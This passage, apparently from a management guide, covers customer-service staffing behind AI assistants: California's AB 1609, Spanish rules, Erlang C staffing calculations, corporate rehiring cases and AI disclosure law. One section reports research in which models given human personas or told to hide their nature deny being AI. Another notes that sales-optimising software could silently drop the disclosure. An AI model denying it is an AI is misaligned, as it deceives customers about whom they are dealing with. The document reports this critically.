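A threshold has little effect if the company can choose when it applies. Under AB 1609 it applies during "regular business hours". In the June version these were the hours when the company customarily ran administrative, managerial or customer service functions. The enacted text mentions only customer service, so if a company's offices are open until eight but its help line closes at six, its regular hours may end at six. The text also states that regular hours include ten hours a day over five days or eight hours a day over seven, which may be a minimum, though the wording is unclear.

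Spain requires customer service during business hours, which for an online business are the times when customers can make purchases. Read literally, this means that a web shop that never closes needs customer service all night. Companies that supply basic services continuously, such as electricity, must also take reports of interruptions 24 hours a day. The same principle makes sense for AI-enabled products. An assistant that takes orders or changes bookings at night can make mistakes then, so a company with nobody on duty at night should at least limit what the assistant may do.

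Exceptions need the same care. CalChamber's April letter asked legislators to excuse sudden and extreme rises in demand, supplier failures and economic shocks. AB 1609 now excuses unforeseen circumstances beyond a company's reasonable control, as well as emergencies and IT or telecommunications outages. A busy December is predictable, so it should not qualify. But the law does not specify whose technology has to fail. If a company's AI assistant breaks down and thousands of customers ask for a person at once, the company might call this an outage and claim the exception when customers most need a person.

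The April version of the bill had a much wider exception, for cases where pressure to meet the time limits might lead to more fraud, unauthorised access or financial harm. Almost any company that verifies callers' identities could have claimed it, and the enacted text omits it. An internal requirement is safer if it lists the few events that qualify as exceptions and makes failures of the company's own systems a reason to call in extra staff.

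### Good faith and the burden of proof

Under AB 1609, a company makes a good-faith effort if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. A prosecutor therefore needs to show more than that customers waited 40 minutes, because the company can produce a staffing plan that looked reasonable when managers wrote it and blame the long waits on bad luck. Customers cannot sue under the law themselves.

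In its June letter, CalChamber asked legislators to remove the words "designed and intended" because courts would have to examine a company's motives as well as its standards. Removing them would have made the test simpler but perhaps weaker, because a slow standard can look commercially reasonable if most companies in an industry answer slowly. Legislators kept the words, which at least require the company to have aimed for 15 minutes.

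Judging good faith also requires evidence that may not exist. The Reason Foundation pointed out that the March version did not require companies to log or report their response times, so the attorney general would have had to rely on complaints. That version did require companies to run a complaints process for customers who could not reach a person. The summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show that legislators later dropped this process, and they never added a duty to keep records. The weakness the foundation identified is therefore greater in the final law.

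In Spain, by contrast, the company has to prove it met its obligations, so missing records count against it. It must also measure its service every year, have an accredited auditor check the measurements, publish the results and keep the documents for at least five years. Smaller providers of basic services can sometimes do this every two years. Spain's law should therefore be much easier to enforce than California's, but nobody can yet tell whether it shortens waits more, because companies are still adapting to both laws.

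California's law also leaves open what counts as one violation, which affects the size of the penalties. The business coalition did not want prosecutors to count each customer or call separately. If they did, 1,000 late connections could cost a company up to $9,995,000 ($5,000 for the first and $10,000 for each of the other 999). If they treated a month of late connections as a single violation, the company would pay at most $5,000, far less than the cost of hiring another agent. A staffing requirement should therefore define what counts as one miss, even where no fine depends on it.

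Good faith is a poor standard inside a company because managers can nearly always show that they tried. It is more useful to record whether the company met the staffing threshold and, separately, the reason for any shortfall. The reason may excuse the manager, but it should not change the recorded result.

### Speed and quality

The business groups' other main objection is that agents who are short of time make mistakes. CalChamber gives the example of a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. The agent has to verify the death, the caller's identity and the legal documents, and one who hurries may send the money to a fraudster. Calls also take longer when the agent is new or the caller speaks another language.

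AB 1609 limits waits and time on hold, so an agent may talk to the executor for as long as necessary. But a company with too few agents and no money to hire more may still shorten conversations, because that is one of the few ways left to shorten the queue. This risk is more a reason to attach a budget to the threshold than to give up the threshold. The company should also avoid setting a maximum handling time (the time an agent spends on one contact) for cases that involve identity checks.

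A single limit can also delay urgent cases. CalChamber noted in its June letter that companies need to put emergencies and fraud ahead of routine questions. They can do this by setting different thresholds for different kinds of request. Spain already requires companies to give older and disabled customers priority on the phone.

Instead of a time limit, the Reason Foundation proposed a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved, by a person or a machine. This is closer to what customers want, and it would not penalise a company that needs few agents because its AI assistant has become good enough. But someone has to decide when a problem is solved, and a company may be tempted to count every customer who stops writing as a solved case. Spain uses both kinds of standard. Besides the three-minute limit, companies have 15 working days to resolve most complaints and five days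 to respond to billing problems. When a continuous basic service is interrupted, they have two hours to tell customers what they know. These deadlines protect customers who reach an agent quickly but get no answer.

Both sides had a stake in the bill. Its opponents would have to pay for the agents, and its sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, is a union that also wants to protect workers from replacement by AI. CalChamber predicted that requiring businesses to offer a phone line would force each one to run dozens of call centres, but did not show how it reached this estimate. Legislators dropped that requirement anyway.

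### A finished requirement

The table turns "customers can get help" into a requirement for an online shop whose AI assistant answers first. All the figures are illustrative.

| Part | Entry in the Value Register |
|---|---|
| Threshold | 95% of customers who ask for a person reach an agent who can deal with their problem within three minutes, measured each week. The share is at least 80% in every opening hour, measured over four weeks. Anyone still waiting after 10 minutes may choose an appointment within one business day or stay in the queue. |
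| Clock | Starts at the first request in any wording, by phone or chat. Customers who hang up after three minutes count as misses. |
| Hours | 8 am to 10 pm every day, including sales periods. Outside these hours the assistant cannot cancel orders or refuse refunds. |
| Owner | The head of customer service, who may hire temporary staff and postpone advertising campaigns. |
| Budget | Wages for the agreed number of agents, plus a reserve for peaks. Only the executive who signed for the value may approve a cut. |
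| Exceptions | Failures of the public telephone network and officially declared emergencies. Busy seasons, staff holidays and breakdowns of the assistant do not count. |
| Proof | The time of every request, answer and transfer, with a monthly report by hour of the day. The company keeps the records for five years. |

The laws leave the owner and the budget most open. Spain's comes closest to specifying them, because it requires companies to give customer service adequate human, technical and organisational means, which they may adjust to the season. Legislators can leave the rest to the company and penalise poor results. But inside the company, a missed threshold may have no consequences unless a particular manager must respond and has the money to do so. The head of customer service may also need a say over advertising, because a campaign that doubles orders also increases the number of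 people who need help.

Before the executives sign, the team can give the draft and a month of real or invented call records to two people who did not write it. If the two disagree about whether the company passed, the wording needs more work. The team also has to calculate how many agents the threshold requires, because executives who accept three minutes may change their minds when they see the wage bill.

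## Staffing a help line behind an AI assistant

Before executives promise customers a person within three minutes, they need to know how many people that takes. When an AI assistant answers first, the number depends on how many customers it passes to a person, known as hand-overs, and on how long each of those calls lasts. A team can work out the staffing in six steps:

1. Forecast the hand-overs for each hour of the week.
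2. Estimate the handling time.
3. Choose a service level.
4. Calculate how many people have to be on duty.
5. Add cover for breaks, training, holidays and sickness.
6. Give staff the authority to fix the problems they hear about.

### Forecasting the calls

A small error in estimating the assistant's success rate can cause a large error in the staffing plan. If 400 customers contact an online shop in a busy hour and the assistant settles 85% of their questions, the other 60 customers need a person. If it settles only 80%, that number rises by a third, to 80. The team should therefore forecast the number of customers handed over to staff directly from recent records, and include those who come back because the first answer did not help.

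Handling time is harder to estimate because the average from before the assistant was introduced is probably too low. The assistant takes the easy questions first, so the remaining calls tend to be longer. Some customers also arrive annoyed or have to explain everything again.

The best evidence on hand-overs comes from an experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 customer service chats from August 2024. The company randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to supervise an AI agent that handled some standard problems. The other workers handled all their chats themselves.

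The AI agent handled 11,069 chats and finished 35% of them without help. A monitoring algorithm passed 44% to workers because the problem was too difficult for the agent, and 9% because the customer was frustrated or doubtful. Workers took over the remaining 12% on their own initiative.

Wang and colleagues compared these chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start. Chats about difficult problems took about 21% longer, and chats with frustrated customers about 50% longer (log differences of 0.191 and 0.408). Customers with difficult problems were as satisfied as usual. Frustrated customers gave ratings almost a point lower on a five-point scale and were six percentage points more likely to contact the company again about the same problem. Workers also made less effort with frustrated customers, perhaps because they thought they could do little to improve the outcome.

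Chats that workers took over on their own initiative were only 9.5% longer. Workers usually stepped in earlier in these chats, which suggests that an assistant should not wait for a customer to get angry before handing over the chat. But the workers chose which chats to take over, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

The figures cover whole chats, including the AI agent's part, so they do not show that workers spent more time on each customer. A company planning its staffing should measure only the time its workers are occupied, including any time they spend writing notes after the call.

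How the assistant hands over a customer may also affect handling time. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, surveyed customers about "warm" transfers, in which the first agent explains the problem to the next one, and "cold" transfers, in which the customer starts again. Customers preferred warm transfers even when they had to wait longer. Engineers could offer some of the same benefit by building the assistant to pass on an accurate summary.

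The examples below use the service level from the finished requirement, 95% within three minutes. The team should also calculate a few alternatives so that executives can see what each one costs.

### Calculating the staff

The standard tool for staffing a help line is the Erlang C formula. Its inputs are the number of calls per hour, the average handling time in minutes (*h*) and the number of people on duty (*N*).

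The calculation starts with the load, *A*, which is the number of calls per hour multiplied by *h* and divided by 60. Sixty calls of six minutes each make 360 minutes of work per hour, so the load is 6. This is the number of people who would be busy if the calls arrived in perfect order and nobody was ever idle.

The rest of the formula has four parts:

- S = 1 + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)!
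- D = A^N/N! × N/(N − A)
- Chance that a caller has to wait: C = D ÷ (S + D)
- Share of callers who reach a person within *t* minutes: 1 − C × e^(−(N − A) × t/h)

The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller whole number, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The constant *e* is about 2.718. The last line depends on *N* − *A*, the spare capacity. The queue clears faster when more people are spare or calls are shorter.

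With eight people, S is about 300.1 and D about 166.6. The chance that a caller has to wait is 166.6 ÷ 466.8, or 0.357. For a three-minute limit, the exponent is −(8 − 6) × 3/6 = −1, and e^(−1) is about 0.368. The share of callers who reach a person within three minutes is therefore 1 − 0.357 × 0.368, or about 87%.

Six people are not enough for a load of exactly 6, because they would all have to talk every minute of every hour. Calls arrive unevenly, so an agent is sometimes idle, and the team can never make up the lost time. In the model, the queue grows without limit.

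The table gives the results for different numbers of staff.

| People on duty | Answered within 3 minutes | Answered within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Queue grows without limit | Queue grows without limit |
| 7 | 63% | 95% |
| 8 | 87% | 99.8% |
| 9 | 96% | Over 99.9% |

Nine people meet the target. Eight would be enough for a 15-minute limit like California's, so the stricter promise requires one more person on duty. With eight, about 13% of customers would wait more than three minutes, instead of 4%. The ninth person is therefore needed even though the nine agents spend only two-thirds of their time on calls, which may look wasteful to a manager.

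### Cover and authority

The formula gives the number of people available to take calls, but a company has to employ more than that. If breaks, training, holidays and sickness take up 30% of paid time, the shop needs 9 ÷ 0.7, rounded up to 13, people on the rota to have nine available. A common mistake is to add 30% to nine, which gives only 12.

Under the finished requirement, the help line was to be open from 8 am to 10 pm every day, or 98 hours a week. If every hour were equally busy, keeping nine people on duty would take 882 hours of work and 1,260 paid hours a week. At 35 hours a week each, that is 36 full-time jobs. A real shop has quiet hours and would need fewer staff, so the team should repeat the calculation for each hour.

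The team should also monitor how the work affects staff absence. Wang and colleagues warn that people who handle only failed AI conversations deal with frustrated customers all day, which may exhaust them. Giving them ordinary calls as well could help, and would keep them familiar with common problems.

Authority affects the calculation because agents who cannot grant a remedy have to ask somebody else or tell the customer to call back. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied after-sales chats at Alibaba in an earlier experiment. Identifying the problem took an average of 36 seconds, but the whole chat lasted almost eight minutes. They explain that agents often needed the seller or an internal system to approve a solution. Within three days, 38% of customers came back with the same problem.

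Some of this delay is unavoidable because some refunds need a check. But suppose 12 of the shop's 60 calls come from customers who call back because their first agent was not allowed to help. If the shop lets agents settle these cases at once and the repeat calls stop, eight people can meet the target instead of nine. The saving on staff might cover the cost of a higher refund limit.

### When the assistant improves

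Now suppose the engineers improve the assistant so that it settles 90% of questions instead of 85%. Hand-overs fall from 60 to 40 an hour. The remaining calls are harder and take ten minutes each.

The work has increased from 360 to 400 minutes an hour, so the load is now about 6.7. Nine people used to answer 96% of calls within three minutes, but they would now answer only 84% in that time. Ten would answer 94%, just below the target, and 11 would answer 97%. The shop therefore needs two more people on duty, even though it gets a third fewer calls.

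The load has risen by only 11%, but longer calls also make the queue clear more slowly. When calls last six minutes, an agent is fairly likely to become free within the three minutes a customer is willing to wait. This is less likely when calls last ten minutes, so the shop needs more spare agents to meet the same waiting-time target.

Under the same assumptions as before, keeping 11 people on duty takes 44 full-time staff instead of 36. The software change therefore requires hiring eight more people, so whoever controls the wage budget should know about it before the engineers release it.

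A manager who looks only at the number of calls might cut two positions, because seven people would be enough if the 40 calls still took six minutes each. At ten minutes each, those seven people would answer only 22% of calls within three minutes, and the average wait would be about 26 minutes.

Ten minutes is a pessimistic assumption, though. If the 20 calls that disappeared had taken three minutes each, the other 40 already averaged seven and a half, and would have to become a third longer to reach ten. The Alibaba experiment makes some increase plausible, but it did not measure agents' time separately. If average handling time stayed at seven and a half minutes, eight people would almost exactly meet the target. Nine would be enough if it rose to about eight and a half.

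The team therefore cannot predict from the number of hand-overs alone whether a better assistant will reduce the number of staff needed. Before changing the rota, the team can release the new version to a small share of customers, time the calls that reach a person, and run the formula again.

Dada and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model, in which a company chooses how many agents to employ, how much to spend on training a chatbot and when agents should pass customers on to an expert. In some of their numerical examples, the chatbot makes it worthwhile for agents to give each customer better service, and staffing does not fall. These results are calculated, not observed in real companies, but they suggest that a manager should consider using the saved time to serve customers better before cutting jobs. *Learning When to Automate* (2026), another queueing study,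 also treats the use of automation and the allocation of human staff as one decision.

### What the formula leaves out

Erlang C is simple because it makes strong assumptions. Erlang for Excel's *Erlang C*, a page in a software manual, lists several of them:

- Calls arrive at random.
- Handling times vary in a particular way (an exponential distribution), with many short calls and a few very long ones.
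- Customers wait for as long as it takes, in the order in which they called.
- Any free agent can take any call.

The formula also assumes that the average number of calls stays the same long enough for the queue to settle down.

The Erlang C formula assumes that callers wait until someone answers, but some real customers hang up. In *Does the Erlang C model fit in real call centers?*, Robbins, Medeiros and Harrison compared the formula with a more realistic simulation and found that its predictions could be significantly wrong. A related model, Erlang A, allows for callers who hang up, but its results are harder to calculate, as Robbins notes in *Evaluating the Performance of the Erlang Models for Call Centers*.

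Callers who hang up shorten the queue for everyone else, so Erlang C can overestimate how long the remaining callers wait. The finished requirement counts callers who hang up after three minutes as misses, so this overestimate does not mean the company needs fewer staff.

The formula is too optimistic when some of its other assumptions fail. A faulty update to the assistant can send a hundred customers to the help line at once, but the formula assumes calls arrive at random. If only two of the nine agents speak French, French-speaking customers effectively have a two-person help line. The forecast may also be wrong. With 70 calls an hour instead of 60, nine agents would answer 86% within three minutes instead of 96%.

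The formula is still useful for a first estimate and for showing whether staffing needs will rise or fall. A company with several languages or specialist teams should then simulate its own help line, using recorded calls. Chats need a different model because one person can handle several at once; workers in the Alibaba experiment averaged about three.

### Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut jobs before it had a sound forecast. In July 2025 it announced 90 job cuts, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. It planned to replace 45 of these jobs with a voice bot to answer customers' phone enquiries. The bank said the technology had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

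The staff gave a different account. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, calls were increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August 2025 the bank reversed the 45 cuts and apologised. It told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). The workers could keep their jobs, move to another role in the bank or leave with a redundancy payment. The union says managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months.

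A rough calculation would have raised doubts about the plan. If 45 people work 35 hours a week and are available for calls 70% of the time, they provide about 1,100 hours a week. Spread over 2,000 calls, that is 33 minutes per call, which is very long for an ordinary enquiry. The bank may have expected other savings, such as shorter calls, so this does not prove its figures were wrong. But somebody should have asked what the 45 people would otherwise have been doing.

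The saving of 2,000 calls a week was also less than 1% of the contact centre's total. The centre receives about 50,000 calls a day, according to Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*, so a slight rise in demand could cancel the saving even if the voice bot worked as intended. The bank has not published the call records needed to settle its argument with the union.

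Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service agents again in 2025 after replacing staff with AI (Bussewitz, 2026). Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs.

The report does not give the number of people Klarna hired. The case shows that the company wanted more human agents than it still had, but not that it needed as many as before. It may have hired only a small team for difficult calls.

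### How common reversals are

Companies do not always announce when they reverse such cuts, as Bussewitz points out, so it is hard to know how many have. Several firms have asked managers instead, and most of those firms sell services to employers.

The most direct figure comes from a survey of hiring managers in the United States and Canada by the recruitment company Robert Half. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports that just under a third of those who had cut a role primarily because of AI later hired someone for the same or a similar role. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) gives the figure as 29% and the survey size as 2,000 managers. About 38% said they had underestimated the need for people to check quality.

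About 30% of the surveyed managers who had cut a role had refilled it, so reversals were not rare in this group, but the survey does not show that most cuts fail. Finance had the highest rate of refilling, at 44%, and customer support had a lower one. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it has an interest in the result, although that does not make the figure wrong.

Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, surveyed 321 customer service managers in October 2025 and found that only 20% had reduced the number of human agents because of AI (Gartner, 2026). Most said that staffing was steady even though they served more customers. In a March 2025 poll of 163 managers, 95% planned to keep human agents (Gartner, 2025). Both surveys recorded what managers reported and intended, and did not measure whether customers received good service.

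Gartner's better-known figure is a prediction that by 2027, half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles. In another release, Gartner (2026) predicts that over half of customer service organisations will double their technology spending by 2028 without an equivalent cut in staff.

Forrester reports that 55% of employers regret laying off workers for AI, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026). Forrester also expects companies to reverse half of these layoffs, often by hiring abroad or at much lower pay. The 55% figure doesn't show how many employers have rehired, and hiring someone abroad for less money would count as a reversal without restoring the original job.

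### Evidence for smaller teams

The surveys and company cases give an incomplete picture because AI assistants have improved quickly. Commonwealth Bank, for example, later built a larger system with Microsoft. In May 2026, about 84.6% of its self-service messaging conversations ended with the problem resolved inside the messaging channel, Tarre reports. The system sends simple questions to a bot, takes regulated matters such as fraud disputes through a fixed process and transfers seemingly vulnerable customers to a specialist.

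This is a high rate for a large bank, but it is the bank's own figure and covers only self-service messaging, not the 50,000 daily phone calls. It is also unclear how the bank decides that a problem is resolved. Even so, a company that can move many customers from the phone to an assistant like this may need fewer agents.

The Alibaba experiment also found benefits from using AI. When the AI agent finished a chat alone, it took about half as long as a person would have, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Workers who supervised it gave better service in the chats they handled themselves, probably because they switched between conversations less often. The AI agent dates from 2024, so its 35% success rate is weak evidence of how well current systems perform.

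Some customers prefer AI or do not mind it. In the 2024 consumer survey quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, 19% of respondents did not say they would rather wait for a person. People who have since used better assistants may answer differently. Most people probably want an immediate answer from a machine when they need to reset a password at two in the morning.

AI can also help the human agents. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company as it gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the most skilled ones worked slightly faster but a little less well. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant performed as well as unassisted agents with more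 than six months' experience. Customers were also politer, and fewer new agents quit, which would save the company training costs.

If a 15% gain came entirely from shorter calls, the shop could meet its target with eight people instead of nine in the first scenario, and with ten instead of eleven in the second. It would still need more people after the assistant improved than before. But part of the gain in the study came from agents handling more chats at once, which agents can't do with phone calls.

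Other companies may also gain less. Ni and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,940 new agents and found that an AI assistant shortened chats by only 1.1%, or about six seconds. Customers were slightly more satisfied but just as likely to come back with the same problem. Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, which partly explains the small effect. The best-performing fifth of agents did worse with the assistant, possibly because it interrupted their way of working.

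The difference between 15% and 1.1% is a good reason not to use either number. A company can instead give the tool to some of its agents, compare their handling times with those of agents without it, and put the result into the formula. It should also consider making the tool optional for its best agents.

### Calls that need a person anyway

Bussewitz quotes Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, who says that assistants often have to refer customers to someone who can understand emotions, judge how serious a problem is and be creative within limits. Future assistants may acquire some of these abilities, so a staffing plan that depends on what AI cannot do yet may be out of date within a year.

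To see which work would remain, the team can take a sample of recent hand-overs and imagine that the assistant makes no mistakes. Many of the calls would disappear, including some of the hardest ones, such as a complicated question about an insurance policy. At least four kinds would still reach a person:

- **Exceptions:** a customer asks for a refund that the rules do not allow, and the company wants a person to decide. Managers can reduce these calls by giving the assistant more authority, but they remain answerable for what it does.
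- **Work outside the conversation:** a parcel is missing, and somebody has to search the warehouse. The assistant can explain the delay perfectly, but the customer still has no parcel.
- **Vulnerable customers:** someone is closing the account of a husband who has just died. Commonwealth Bank expects a person to help customers whose words suggest vulnerability, however well its software can answer them.
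- **A request for a person:** the customer simply wants one, and the law or the company has promised it.

The Alibaba results suggest that some customers want more than a correct answer. They rated chats that the AI agent finished alone 0.86 points lower than similar chats with a person, although customers came back with the same problem no more often. Wang and colleagues think the likely reason was how the agent communicated. A more pleasant assistant might close some of that gap, so the team should ask customers about their preference again after each major improvement.

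If 20 calls an hour remain and each takes ten minutes, an average of 3.3 people would be on the phone at once. Six people would answer only 93% of calls within three minutes, so the shop would need seven. Calls would fall from 60 an hour to 20, but the number of people on duty would fall only from nine to seven. Small teams need proportionately more spare capacity because two long calls at once can occupy much of the team. The seven people would be on the phone less than half the time, so the shop could give them written complaints to work on between calls.

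## Choosing how open to be with customers

Programmers can build almost any dialogue between a customer and an AI system. Spiekermann and Winkler compare how two voice assistants answered a user who said "I am so sad" in 2017. Amazon's Alexa replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while Yandex's Russian assistant replied that nobody had said life would be fun. Both programs worked as software, and their replies differed because of what their makers considered a good answer, though the makers may not have thought about it.

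A consent screen depends on the same kind of choice. The consent EVR described earlier calls for information that laypeople can understand at once. Suppose a shop wants to train its assistant on customers' chats. A programmer could put either of these texts on the screen in an afternoon:

- "We may process interaction data to improve our services."
- "We keep your chats for two years and use them to train our assistant. Some of our staff read them. You can say no and still get help."

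Only the second text gives customers enough information to decide. A clearer layout would not make the first text more informative. Before anyone can write the second text, managers have to decide how long the company keeps the chats, who reads them and what happens to customers who refuse. They also have to accept that more customers will refuse.

Managers face similar choices about whether to tell customers they are talking to an AI, what to tell them about its mistakes, and what to announce when the model changes or fails.

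### Telling customers they are talking to an AI

In a chat window, engineers can easily let customers know they are talking to an AI. They can show a label before the first message, keep a banner on the screen and have the assistant introduce itself as an AI. On a phone call, the assistant has to give the notice aloud.

It is harder to make sure the assistant answers honestly when a customer asks whether it is human. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They asked the question in 20 wordings and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model. When the prompt described only a helpful assistant, most of the models identified themselves as AI nearly every time. When it described a person, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most models in text chats.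 When the prompt also forbade the model to admit being an AI, the rate fell below 1.5%. Adding an instruction to always disclose when asked did not raise the rate above 25%.

The results suggest that a marketing department could make an assistant less honest just by giving it a human name and a cheerful personality, though the newer models now available may do better. Managers should therefore approve the persona, and engineers should test the finished assistant with that persona instead of relying on tests of the underlying model. Companies should count evasive answers as failures, as Gausen and colleagues did.

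### What disclosure costs

In an early field experiment, telling customers that they were talking to a chatbot greatly reduced sales. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers learned before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%. These customers were curt with the chatbot and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was weaker when the disclosure came late or the customer had experience with AI.

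A company that cares only about sales would not tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot makes 100 sales in 1,000 calls without this disclosure and 20 with it. If the company uses software that tries several opening sentences and keeps the one that sells most, the software will soon drop the disclosure, even if no manager decides to deceive anyone. To prevent this, managers have to require the disclosure in every opening the software tries.

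Later experiments found smaller effects. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform to different versions of a call from a voice chatbot. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot identified itself at the start. They were more likely to respond when its speech sounded more human, which gives companies another reason to make chatbots hard to tell from people.

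Labelling a chatbot as AI may make almost no difference to how much it persuades people. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) asked 1,500 British adults to chat with a bot that argued for a government policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent one. The statistical test ruled out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People probably learned nothing new from the label, because 98–99% of each group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

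A third group saw the label together with the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group, and participants also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. The equivalent for a shop would be telling customers that it has instructed its assistant to recommend extended warranties. This would probably reduce sales more than an AI label would, but customers would also learn something they are less likely to have guessed.

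These experiments measured different things: purchases, responses to a call and political opinions. The British participants also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so that experiment could not show how many customers would leave as soon as they saw the label. A company should not assume that its loss will be either 80% or zero. Where the law leaves a choice, the company can test different wordings, provided every version is honest.

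People may also lose trust in a colleague or supplier who admits to using AI. Schilke and Reimann found this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants (*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, University of Arizona, 2025). The effect was only slightly weaker among participants with a positive view of technology. But trust fell most when somebody else exposed the use of AI.

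*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that detailed disclosures about AI in news writing lowered readers' trust, while one-line disclosures did not. This suggests showing customers one clear sentence with a link to the details, but the evidence is weak because the study had only 40 participants.

The risk that customers will discover what a company hasn't disclosed can make silence more expensive than disclosure. Suppose disclosure costs a company €2 per customer in lost sales, while each customer who discovers the truth later costs it €20 in cancellations and complaints. Silence is then cheaper only if fewer than one customer in ten finds out. The company may not be able to estimate that share, because thousands of customers can find out at once from a single post on a popular forum.

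Companies also have a reason to disclose that does not depend on profit. A customer who knows that she is talking to an AI can check an important answer or ask for a person. If she buys only because she thinks a person is advising her, the company has made the sale through a false belief. However, the results of Luo and colleagues suggest that some customers reject good advice out of prejudice against machines. A company can respond by telling customers what the assistant does well, such as checking every tariff in seconds.

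### The legal minimum

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction. Disclosing late to protect sales, which softened the effect in 2019, would therefore break the law. A company that puts a chatbot into service under its own name counts as a provider, whether it developed the chatbot or had it developed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026).

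The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as telling people. They do not bind courts, but they show what regulators are likely to expect. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. Periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, which include complaints handling, insurance and financial advice. The assistant must also identify itself when a customer asks what it is or seems confused about it. The following are not enough on their own:

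- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- the word "assistant" without any mention of AI
- a general notice that "services on this website use AI"
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"
- a tone at the start of a phone call

Article 50 makes an exception where it is obvious that the other party is an AI. The Commission limits this to cases that leave almost no doubt, which excludes help-desk chatbots, for example. Nearly everyone in the British experiment did recognise the chatbot, but they were answering a question about it in an online survey. An older customer with an urgent problem might not recognise a chatbot so easily, particularly on the phone.

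California has two relevant laws. One, passed in 2018, applies to businesses of any size that use bots online. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) explains that this law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A prosecutor has to show intent, and a business that clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

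The other is AB 1609, the law with the 15-minute limit for reaching a person. From January 2027, it also bans the large businesses it covers from presenting a customer service chatbot as human, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the business must provide a clear and conspicuous disclosure in the medium the chatbot uses, so a phone bot has to speak it. The good-faith standard covers only the rules on reaching a person, so a good-faith effort does not excuse a missing disclosure.

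A company can meet most of these duties with one honest sentence in the right place and an assistant that does not deny being an AI. Article 50 does not require the company to reveal the assistant's sales instructions or error rate. Article 50(1) also does not apply when an employee properly reviews an AI-drafted reply and sends it herself, but the mere possibility of review is not enough. Other consumer and data protection laws still apply, including the EU's ban on misleading customers about a product's main characteristics. Within those limits, management can choose how much more to tell customers.

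### Limits and mistakes

Many companies put a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under the chat window. The line is easy to add, but it doesn't tell customers which answers to check and may not change what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compares three labels on an AI that tends to agree with its users. A basic AI label had no significant effect on how people saw the system. Explicit warnings about its tendency to agree slightly lowered people's trust in the system and their wish to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. These warnings had little influence on whether people followed its advice.

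A warning does not necessarily protect the company either. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The airline refused to pay because its real policy did not allow claims after the trip.

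In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages (the US$482 mentioned earlier), plus interest and fees. The airline had argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's answers to customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

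The decision does not bind other courts, but the law firm Covington & Burling also advises on its blog Inside Privacy that traders in the EU remain fully responsible for what their chatbots tell consumers.

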